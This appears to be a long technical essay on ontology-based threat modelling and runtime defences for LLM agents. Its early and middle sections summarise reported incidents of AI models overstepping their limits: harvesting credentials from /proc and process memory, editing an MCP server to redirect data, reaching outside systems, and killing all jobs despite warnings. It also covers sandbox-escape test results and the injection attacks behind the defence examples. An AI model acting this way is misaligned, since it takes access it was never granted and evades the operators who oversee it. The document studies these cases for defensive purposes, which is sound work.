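The wiki page *claude mythos preview*, which summarises Anthropic's findings about that model, describes it searching for credentials in /proc, a part of the Linux file system that exposes information about running programs. In some cases the model read credentials for messaging services, source-code systems and Anthropic's own API from other programs' memory. In one case it edited a running MCP server so that data went elsewhere. The rules could not derive the model's access to the stolen credentials from any *acts with* fact, and even a description of the server that had been accurate would be wrong after the edit. The page is a second-hand summary and gives no rates, but one such case is enough to show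 that a list of assigned credentials can be incomplete.

An ontology can allow for this kind of search with another chain of relations:

mayCall ∘ canSearch ∘ stores ⊑ canUse

Here *canSearch* links a tool to a machine whose files or memory the tool can read, and *stores* links the machine to the credentials on it. If the office assistant gained a tool for running code on an employee's laptop, the reasoner would infer that the assistant could use every credential recorded for that laptop.

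The reasoner can't derive anything about a key that is missing from the ABox, and few people could list every key and password that programs have left on their laptop over the years. Isolating the tool again works better than describing what the agent can reach, because if the tool runs on a fresh machine that holds no credentials, the agent can't find a forgotten key there.

#### Isolation that isn't there

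Isolation is also an assertion in the ABox, and it can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

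An architect working from the design of those tests would have recorded no outside connection. The reasoner would then have derived no route to an outside system, without making any logical error.

Finding the mistake afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. That scan missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious.

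Trying to open an outside address from inside the test environment before each run would have taken far less effort. A team can do the same for its own agents and record the measured result in the ABox instead of the intended one. This test would catch an open network, though a failed connection doesn't prove that every route out is blocked.

### Tools that do more than their labels allow

A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes. A developer may have added it so that the agent can run a project's tests, and may label it as a test runner, but it can do everything the code-execution tool could.

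The typing premise requires labels that describe what a tool can do, so an unrestricted shell belongs in every set. The premise fails if someone labels the shell by its purpose instead. With the right labels the argument holds, but nearly every rule matches, and the team learns little from the long list of matches except that the agent has a shell.

Wang and colleagues found that AgentFlow missed some risks, including developers' own wrappers around system commands and wrappers that combine several tools. A function called "summarise repository", for instance, might run a shell command internally. AgentFlow's graph records how a framework connects the parts of an agent, but it does not follow data inside a tool's own code. Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with conventional program analysis to do that.

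An author who is unsure which label to use should choose the broader one, because a label that is too narrow removes a real path from the list, and reviewers never see it. A label that is too broad causes a false alarm, which a reviewer can dismiss after reading the code.

Wang and colleagues would reduce AgentFlow's false alarms by recording whether a tool opens files for reading or for writing. This is safe if the tool's code fixes the choice. If the language model makes the choice through a parameter, the tool can do both, and labelling the tool "read-only" would invalidate the argument for soundness.

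Narrower tools solve the problem. A tool that looks up a single order by its number needs only a modest label, because no argument from the model can make it do more. A team can also label a tool's arguments separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose recipient must come from trusted text, while the message may include the results of a web search. For the office assistant, this would distinguish between including a stranger's words in an email, as happens whenever a reply quotes the question, and letting those words determine who receives it.

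Labels can also go out of date without any visible change. If another company runs a tool on its own server, it can change the code but keep the name and description, so rebuilding the threat model would produce the same list as before. The customer can then protect itself by limiting what the agent sends to that tool and treating whatever it returns as untrusted.

### The price of linking everything

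Unlike coverage and typing, mixing is something the architect can make true simply by drawing all the links. Doing so reduces precision, since an agent with *n* tools, each with one input and one output, has *n*² output-to-input pairs.

| Tools | Output-to-input pairs | Disclosure combinations, if each set contains half the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 125 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,000 |

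The pairs include a tool's link to itself, as when one web page leads the agent to request another. In the office assistant, only 4 of the 16 pairs run from a confidential source to an outward sink, so the labels exclude the other 12 from the disclosure rule. The last column grows faster because each combination involves three tools. Five times as many tools in the same proportions produce 125 times as many combinations.

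All 400 pairs are easy to store. A graph like AgentFlow's represents them with 40 data edges, two per tool, one in each direction between the tool and the agent. The largest graph that Wang and colleagues extracted had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges.

In a graph where any tool's output can reach any tool's input, the arrangement of tools inside one agent has no effect on the result. A disclosure threat exists whenever each of the three sets has at least one member, and the architect could learn that from a list of labelled tools. A diagram adds information only where something prevents data from passing between some of the tools.

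#### Keeping tools apart

Dividing tools between agents is one way to separate them. If a company splits 20 tools evenly among four agents that exchange nothing, each agent has 25 pairs, and the total is 100 instead of 400. If the agents can send each other free text, the output of any tool can reach the input of any other through their messages, and the total is 400 again.

Limiting how much information can pass from untrusted text to the agent is a useful compromise. In Costa and colleagues' system, a separate language model with no tools can read the untrusted text, and the software forces its answer into a fixed format. They rank these formats by how much information each can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which is too little to hold an instruction.

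The office assistant could use such a model to read each customer's email and return only a category (delivery question, complaint or other) and an order number. A hostile email could still lead the model to choose the wrong category or give another customer's order number, so the company would have to check that the order belonged to the sender. But the email could no longer pass the assistant an instruction to open a particular web page. The architect could record the link from the mailbox as carrying a category and a number, and write the taint rule to apply only to free text.

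Whether an agent's data flows can be known in advance depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the tools return. Sending somebody the three latest emails in a mailbox is one example, because the agent can pass the emails on without the main language model reading them. An ordinary data flow diagram describes such a task accurately because its flows are known in advance.

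A request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app is different, because the tasks determine which tools the agent needs. An agent that often handles such requests may use many of its 400 pairs, and removing them would stop it from doing its job.

#### Testing the paths that remain

Static analysis cannot determine whether the agent's planning would ever lead it along a given path, or whether a guard would stop it there. Lv and colleagues therefore test paths by running the agent.

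A successful attack proves that a path works, but a failed one proves much less because the agent might behave differently next time. Suppose a tester tries an attack 100 times under the same conditions and it never succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval), and at that rate an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would succeed about 30 times. Test results are therefore useful for deciding which findings to fix first, but a failed attack is a poor reason to delete a finding.

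### The same action, requested or induced

Suppose now that the description is complete and every label is right. Some differences that matter for security would still be missing from it.

Li and colleagues use the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document, a planted memory or a deceptive message from another agent may have induced it. In either case the agent uses the same tool and credential, and possibly the same arguments, so the two cases are a single path in a threat model.

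More detail in the description would not separate them, because they differ in what happens during a particular run, and the architect writes the ABox before that run. Ordinary logs don't separate them either, because logs record that the agent deleted the file but rarely why.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second layer to their typed graph. The static layer contains the models, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer records the agent's inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions during a run. An auditor can trace the deletion back to the text that led to it, then check where that text came from and whether the user confirmed the action. The recorded reasoning may be unreliable, since the language model wrote it and hostile text may have influenced it too.

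Before a run, the practical response is to make the induced action less harmful. A narrower deletion tool could move files to a folder from which the user can restore them for a month. An isolated agent could work on a copy of the files, so a bad deletion would not affect the originals. Neither measure helps with an email to a stranger, which nobody can take back, so the company has to restrict who the tool can email or rely on checks at run time.

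### Errors without an attacker

Four of the five rules for the office assistant describe what an attacker could do with text, and the fifth checks for excess authority. None covers mistakes by the agent. Costa and colleagues note that language models misinterpret users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

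If the assistant writes its monthly sales summary without opening the notes, no untrusted text enters the session, so the reasoner derives neither misuse nor disclosure. The assistant could still send the summary to every customer instead of the sales team.

Real agents have made errors of this kind. According to *claude mythos preview*, someone asked the model to end one evaluation, and it ended all the evaluation jobs on the system despite explicit warnings to be careful. On another occasion, it posted internal technical material on a public GitHub page against the user's wishes. The source mentions no attacker in either case.

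Such actions appear to be rare. In a September 2026 document that covers a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unsafe actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, and says that they were attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. Even at that rate, a company whose assistants produced 100,000 replies a day could see almost ten unsafe actions a day. The company's actual rate could differ, since its work may be simpler than what Anthropic monitored and its model may be better or worse.

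An ontology can't predict these errors, but it can find the tools with which an error would be expensive. A rule for this purpose has no condition about untrusted text:

mayCall(a, t) ∧ StateChangingTool(t) ∧ BulkTool(t) ⇒ risksCostlyErrorWith(a, t)

A bulk tool can affect many things in a single call. The rule requires such a tool because it would otherwise match every agent that can change anything, and the warning would be useless. A tool that can stop any number of jobs at once would qualify, but one that stops only the single job it is given would not. The office assistant's mail tool would qualify if it accepted a long list of recipients.

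Narrower tools are again the remedy. If the mail tool accepted one recipient per call, the assistant could still send the summary to the wrong person, but it would have to repeat the error hundreds of times to reach every customer. A limit on messages per session would stop the assistant sooner. Neither change requires anyone to know why the model made the mistake.

Isolation limits the damage from errors as well as attacks. An agent that can reach only a test system can't shut down the real one, whether it has misread a request or followed instructions in a hostile document.

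### One diagram, different models

An agent's graph usually has a node for its language model. If the developer replaces that model, the name on the node changes, but the tools, credentials and links stay the same. The reasoner derives the same threats for both versions, although one may be much more likely than the other to carry them out.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests of three models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The tests covered more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

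*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, each with a configuration mistake or a publicly known vulnerability that is easy to find. The model receives a routine system-administration task, and something that would help, such as a file, a credential or an imitation of the internet, is outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give the model permission to leave.

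Siren measures whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Four recent Claude models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The rates of misuse for two earlier models were 12.7 and 25.8 per cent.

Misuse is the most important measure for judging the model's conduct, but somebody checking a threat model would look first at attempts to reach outside the sandbox. Each successful attempt shows a path that a description of the intended sandbox would lack, and well-behaved models took such paths too.

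#### Changes that leave every path in place

Different wording in the prompt can change these rates without altering the graph. Infobae reports that when the researchers described the sandbox and added six rules to the standing instructions, attempts to reach outside it fell by between 68 and 96 per cent, depending on the model. The rules included a ban on using credentials unrelated to the task and a requirement to stop and report anything missing.

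Such rules still belong in the prompt class and not among the guards, but the results show that a team should write them anyway.

Another of Siren's results conflicts with the logic of the path model. Giving the agent a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox cut attempts to reach outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. In an ontology with monotonic rules, an extra tool can add findings but never remove one, so a team that compared only the number of paths would have advised against a tool that made the agent safer.

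#### Why a rate can't simply go into the graph

Attaching these percentages to the model's node and multiplying them through the paths would give each threat a probability that looks more exact than it is. Anthropic says that Siren's rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The flaws are deliberately easy to find, some tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox, and the tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. A prompt injection is also a different kind of pressure from a difficult task, so a low rate in Siren isn't evidence that a model resists hostile emails.

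The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67 per cent of Sonnet 5.5's scenarios, but can't tell whether it causes the models to stay within their boundaries or whether training produced both the suspicion and the restraint. Anthropic also can't fully explain the improvement over earlier models. It attributes some of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this is not enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result.

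A path model and a test measure different parts of the risk. In an engineering article from May 2026, Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

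A threat-modelling ontology describes only the possible damage, so its results for an office assistant stay valid when a safer model replaces a riskier one. A team that rebuilds its threat model after changing the language model will therefore get the same results and learn nothing about the change. The team needs to run new tests with its own tools, prompts and typical tasks. O’Rahilly and Kaviani explain that Anthropic now runs Siren on each new Claude model before deployment. A company that buys its assistant as a finished product should ask the supplier to announce changes of model, since they would not appear in the list of tools or permissions.

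## Can the ontology be used while the agent is running?

A threat model written before the office assistant runs has to treat every email as a possible attack, because nobody knows which emails will arrive. During a run, the software around the language model has access to the employee's request, the call the model has just proposed, the arguments of that call and the results of earlier ones, and it can stop the call before anything happens. It can therefore check whether this message should go to this address now, instead of listing everything that could go wrong with outgoing mail.

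To be used while the agent is running, the ontology needs rules about actions. Xiong and colleagues wrote such rules for SecureGARD, a system from November 2026 that checks each tool call against an OWL ontology before the call runs.

### From a tool call to a decision

SecureGARD first maps the proposed call to an action class, such as *SendEmailAction*, which covers every mail tool. It also records the call's effects, each argument's role (such as recipient) and source, and whether the call belongs to the current plan.

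The TBox connects classes of action to classes of state through four relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires(a, s) | State s must hold before action a | Sending mail requires a verified recipient |
| establishes(a, s) | A successful a makes s true | Saving a draft establishes that a draft exists |
| invalidates(a, s) | A successful a makes s false or unusable | Editing a contact invalidates an earlier check of the address |
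| observes(a, s) | The structured result of a can show whether s holds | Looking up a contact can show whether an address is right |

The ABox holds the facts that the software has verified during the current task. For a proposed action x, SecureGARD subtracts those facts from the action's requirements:

M = Req(x) \ State(ABox)

M is the set of requirements that nothing has yet met. The call then gets one of three decisions:

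- **Forbidden**, if it breaks the *execution boundary*, a set of fixed limits based on the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the origin of the arguments.
- **Waiting**, if it stays within the boundary but M is not empty.
- **Ready**, if it stays within the boundary and M is empty.

One of the fixed limits, an axiom in the initial ontology, forbids any action that changes something unless the action follows from the user's original goal or an approved revision of the plan.

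A waiting call gives the agent a chance to recover. SecureGARD tells the model which requirement is missing, and the model can propose another action to meet it. That action has to pass the same checks. After each successful call, the software updates the ABox:

new ABox = (old ABox \ invalidated facts) ∪ established facts ∪ observed facts

A fact is recorded as observed only if the tool's structured result confirms it. The model's own statements and free text in an email are not sufficient.

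OWL could not do all of this alone, because under the open-world assumption a reasoner cannot conclude from a missing fact that a requirement is unmet. SecureGARD's subtraction treats the missing fact as not established, much as Brazhuk's MINUS query did. The update also removes facts, which OWL's monotonic inference cannot do, so a call that was ready can go back to waiting.

### The payroll file

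Xiong and colleagues illustrate the three decisions with a user who asks an agent to send payroll.pdf to Dora. The agent reads an email containing an attacker's address for Dora and a claim that the address is already verified. The model proposes to send the file to that address.

1. Sending mail requires a verified recipient. The claim in the email cannot establish that fact, so the call waits.
2. The *observes* relation identifies a contact lookup as a way to check the address.
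3. The lookup passes the same checks, runs and returns Dora's real address.
4. The two addresses conflict, so SecureGARD now forbids the original call, and the file stays where it is.

If the email had contained Dora's real address, the same lookup would have released the call. A simple permission check at step 1 could only have refused a legitimate request or relied on the email. However, the method depends on the contact list. If outsiders could edit the list, the lookup would confirm any address they entered.

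### Revising the rules offline

Someone has to supply the rule that sending mail requires a verified recipient. SecureGARD starts with a small ontology and adds axioms from training runs on AgentDojo. This benchmark simulates office, banking, Slack and travel applications and plants prompt injections in the data that agents read.

1. The software discards failures that came from bad planning, broken tools or unreliable observations. The remaining failures suggest a missing or incorrect rule.
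2. GPT-4o reads summaries of this evidence and proposes axioms. It may use only the four relations and the classes already in the ontology.
3. Each axiom needs support from several separate user tasks. A *requires* axiom needs cases where the action could not proceed without the state, and others where it succeeded with it.
4. HermiT, an OWL 2 reasoner, checks that the revised ontology doesn't contradict itself. Another check confirms that a protected set of earlier conclusions still follows.
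5. Held-out validation tasks can veto an axiom but cannot count as support for it.
6. The software picks the smallest acceptable revision. After the last round it freezes the TBox, and nothing that happens in deployment can change it.

The freeze prevents an attacker from teaching a deployed agent a new rule by sending it emails. Automatic checks replace the expert who would otherwise review each axiom. The reasoner's check is the weakest, because an absurd axiom can still be consistent. For example, "Sending mail requires an empty calendar" contradicts nothing, so only the evidence from training and validation could rule it out.

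The process can learn only what the vocabulary can express. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their four relations do not cover richer temporal and conditional dependencies, or dependencies between actions. A rule such as "send at most three replies an hour" would need a new relation, which a person would have to add.

### Results on three benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues tested the frozen ontology on AgentDojo and on two benchmarks not used in training. The first, ASB (Agent Security Bench), consists of short tasks, and the team used only its prompt-injection attacks, leaving out memory poisoning. The second, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), has 60 longer tasks and 560 attack cases. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a defence and then with SecureGARD. "Clean" tasks contain no attack.

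| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% |
| ASB | GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% |
| ASB | Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% |

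No attack succeeded in any row. The AgentDojo result with GPT-4o-mini covers four random seeds and 1,908 attacked runs. The loss of useful work varies a great deal. It is modest for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, but the figure may slightly understate the loss, because it appears to cover all 97 of the benchmark's user tasks, including the half that Xiong and colleagues had set aside for training and validation.

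AgentDyn better shows how much SecureGARD reduces task completion when an agent has to change its plans. With SecureGARD, GPT-4o-mini completed 12 of the 60 tasks instead of 28. Li, Wen and colleagues designed every task so that the agent learns what to do next only from what it reads, as when a checkout page requires it to log in first. They count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. The office assistant's work is closer to AgentDyn's tasks, since the assistant should act on some requests from strangers, such as a customer's question about a delivery. The axiom that ties actions to the user's goal probably blocks some useful steps of this kind, although Xiong and colleagues don't break down the failures.

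In the Qwen rows for AgentDyn, the newer model resisted nearly all the attacks unaided, so SecureGARD added about two percentage points of security while reducing completed work by 47 points. Li, Wen and colleagues describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, and suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the standard attack wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with fixed attacks often overstate a defence's protection, because many defences that block these attacks fail once an attacker adapts the wording. Nobody has published a test of SecureGARD against adapted attacks, so its zeros apply only to attackers who don't adjust.

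### How much of the protection came from the ontology?

Besides its ontology, SecureGARD has a separate step that, before the model sees a tool's result, alters suspect parts and preserves the other fields. Xiong and colleagues traced what happened in all 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini.

| Event | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The processing step altered at least one tool result | 421 | 88.3% |
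| The model proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 | 8.0% |
| SecureGARD rejected or deferred such an action | 13 | 2.7% |
| Such an action went ahead | 26 | 5.5% |
| The attack succeeded | 0 | 0% |

The rows overlap because a run can contain several proposals. At the undefended rate of 27.3 per cent, about 130 of the 477 attacks would have succeeded. With SecureGARD, the model proposed a matching action in only 38 runs, so most of the attacks had failed before there was an action to check against the ontology. The most likely reason is that the processing step had already removed or damaged the injected text.

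The ontology had mixed results on the proposals that reached it. It stopped or deferred at least one proposal in 13 runs and let at least one through in 26. None of those 26 runs completed the attack, because an action can match the attacker's goal without achieving it. For example, an email might go to the address the attacker wanted but not contain the stolen data. Even so, the decision procedure had classed those actions as ready.

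Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Part removed | Effect on attacks | Effect on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping of calls to action classes | No more than 1.7% succeed | Down 34.1 points |
| Reasoning over ABox facts | 0.21% succeed | Not reported in the text |
| Recovery from waiting | None succeed | Down 8.3 points |
| Axiom tying actions to the user's goal | 1.7% succeed | Up slightly |

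In a set of 477 runs, 1.7 per cent is eight attacks and 0.21 per cent is one. Removing any single part let through only a small fraction of the roughly 130 attacks that succeed against an undefended agent. The parts may compensate for one another, and if so, removing one at a time understates their combined effect. No variant switches off the processing step while leaving the ontology in place, which is the comparison that would settle the matter.

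The axiom about the user's goal, which had the largest effect on security, also depends little on ontology. An ordinary program could enforce the same restriction, and SecureGARD has an equivalent check outside the ontology that Xiong and colleagues had to remove along with the axiom.

The evidence for the learned axioms is clearer. On ASB with GPT-4o-mini, the system with its initial ontology reduced the attack success rate from 49.1 to 4.3 per cent. Adding 24 axioms, proposed by GPT-4o and learned from AgentDojo, reduced it to zero, while clean task success fell from 36.5 to 34.8 per cent. The axioms therefore also worked on tools they were not learned from, though most of the reduction in attacks came before they were added.

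On this evidence, the ontology contributed more to usefulness than to security. Removing the action classes cut the agent's clean task success by more than half, and removing the option of waiting cut it by several more points. Some of the first loss may have occurred because the system works badly without its central component. Still, a defence that can ask for a missing fact should need to refuse less often.

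### Labelling data instead of classifying actions

Another way to judge a call is information-flow control, which labels data and checks whether data with those labels may go where the call would send it. For a "send mail" call, the check uses only the message's contents and recipients, so the assistant's software doesn't need to classify the type of action.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

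readers {A, B, C} combined with readers {B, C, D} → readers {B, C}

trusted combined with untrusted → untrusted

Besides the rule that every recipient must be a permitted reader, FIDES can require that an action with consequences result from trusted data only.

Under these policies, one untrusted email makes an ordinary agent's whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can then do nothing of consequence. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted results away from the main model. It stores each result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model can write "send the contents of this variable to Anna" without reading those contents. Costa and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo's clean tasks, using GPT-4o.

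| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent fell for 152 injections when nothing checked its calls. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after correcting some of the benchmark's verdicts. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks, compared with 8 per cent more with GPT-4o, a weaker model.

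The labels made the security result easier to achieve, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That was a sensible way to get a clear baseline, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. If it labels its customer records as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write to them, the policies will let the attack through.

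#### Plans written in advance

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers helped to develop, separates the agent's decisions from its data more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy on which values it accepts. These policies can be more specific than a comparison of labels, but the protection depends on somebody writing each one correctly.

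The program is written before the agent reads anything, so neither an injection nor a legitimate instruction that the agent reads later can add a step to it. On AgentDyn, where every task needs steps that the agent discovers along the way, Li, Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks and suffered no successful attacks, the same result as an agent that does nothing. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30.3 per cent of clean tasks, about half as many as SecureGARD.

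A fixed plan can also do harm if it uses bad data. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. Tuesday's plan is exactly what the user wants, but the account number belongs to an attacker. Their system, SPA, keeps the "untrusted" label on the saved number, so the payment fails the integrity check on Tuesday. The office assistant's notes file could carry labels in the same way, which would allow it to distrust only the notes from strangers.

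SPA's checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but they also reduced clean task success from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent, mainly because many legitimate tasks require actions that depend on outside data. For example, paying a real invoice means using an account number that came from someone else.

#### Labels that spread

Labels get stricter as data mixes, and in a long task they can end up restricting almost everything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this *label creep* in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated cooperating agents without using language models, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

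The share depended on how the agents were arranged. With five agents and tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending every message through a central coordinator raised it by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents helped, as did using more agents, though more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. The fixed answer formats in FIDES, such as yes or no, serve this purpose.

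#### What each approach misses

Both approaches would have protected the payroll file. FIDES would label the recipient's address "untrusted" because it came from an email, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call. SecureGARD would also block the call because of the missing fact, and the agent could use its *observes* relation to work out how to find the right address.

SecureGARD's axioms and data labels differ when the recipient is genuine but the content is wrong. Suppose the office assistant replies to a real customer and includes another customer's address. The recipient is verified, so the *requires* axiom for sending mail is satisfied. None of SecureGARD's four relations records who may read a piece of data, but a confidentiality label does. An axiom can require that an order exist before the assistant confirms its delivery, but labels can't, because they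 record only who wrote the text or may read it.

A system could use both. *APPA* (2026) pairs labels on data with a log of past events that software can add to but not edit. A blocked agent can look for a way to recover, as with SecureGARD's waiting decision. The model can influence which way the agent tries, but it cannot create an authorisation. *APPA* also avoids prematurely blocking data from unlabelled tools at intermediate steps, which would help a company that adopts labels gradually.

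### Auditing a run afterwards

Any check can let a harmful call through, and somebody then has to find out how it happened. Li and colleagues designed Agent-BOM, their two-layer typed graph from May 2026, for this job. The name refers to a software bill of materials, but Agent-BOM covers an agent's behaviour as well as its parts. Its formal definition is:

B = (A, V, E, α)

A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges, and α a function that attaches security attributes such as source, integrity and user confirmation. Seven types of node describe the agent's fixed parts, and another seven describe the steps of a run. Edges between the two layers record, for example, which tool a decision selected.

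An audit rule specifies where to start, how to search backwards for the cause and forwards for the effects, and the conditions for a verdict. Li and colleagues wrote one rule for each entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents. They tested the rule for tool misuse on an attack that used the agent's long-term memory. A command to delete the agent's workspace was stored there, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent retrieved and ran it in a later session.

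| Part of the rule | What the audit looks for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A tool call with dangerous arguments | A call that deletes the workspace |
| Backward search | The context and decision behind the call | A stored memory that began as outside text |
| Forward search | The result of the call | The workspace is gone |
| Verdict | Danger, untrusted influence and a real effect together | Tool misuse |

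The graph connects the deletion to text that arrived in an earlier session, so the investigator knows which memory to erase and can search for other sessions that used it.

The evidence for Agent-BOM is this attack and three others, which Li and colleagues staged in the open-source agent OpenClaw, running GPT-5. In one, a malicious add-on for weather forecasts sent local files to an outsider. In another, a tampered message changed one agent's task and then spread to a second agent. In the last, a rogue agent persuaded another to send email without the user's confirmation. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four attack chains. But Li and colleagues knew what each attack was when they ran the audit, and they report no false-alarm rate from ordinary runs. The scenarios show that the graph can represent such attacks, which is much easier than finding unknown ones among thousands of harmless sessions.

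Some of the conditions also require judgements about meaning. The rule for goal hijacking depends on whether the agent's goal deviates from the user's request, which can't be determined from the edges of a graph. A person or another language model has to decide, and two auditors could disagree.

The graph can only be as complete as the records it is built from. Li and colleagues had to add recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how it assembled each prompt, which a customer of a closed product could not do. They warn that coarse logs, or gaps in the records of memory and messages, will leave paths incomplete. Some runtime defences record part of the evidence themselves. AGATE, for example, stores the grounds for each decision so that investigators can replay it.

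An audit happens too late to prevent the folder's deletion, but the team can use the audit records to correct the threat model. If the office assistant's graph contains a call to a calendar tool that is missing from the ABox, the description is incomplete, even if the call did no harm. The team can then add the tool and run the reasoner again.
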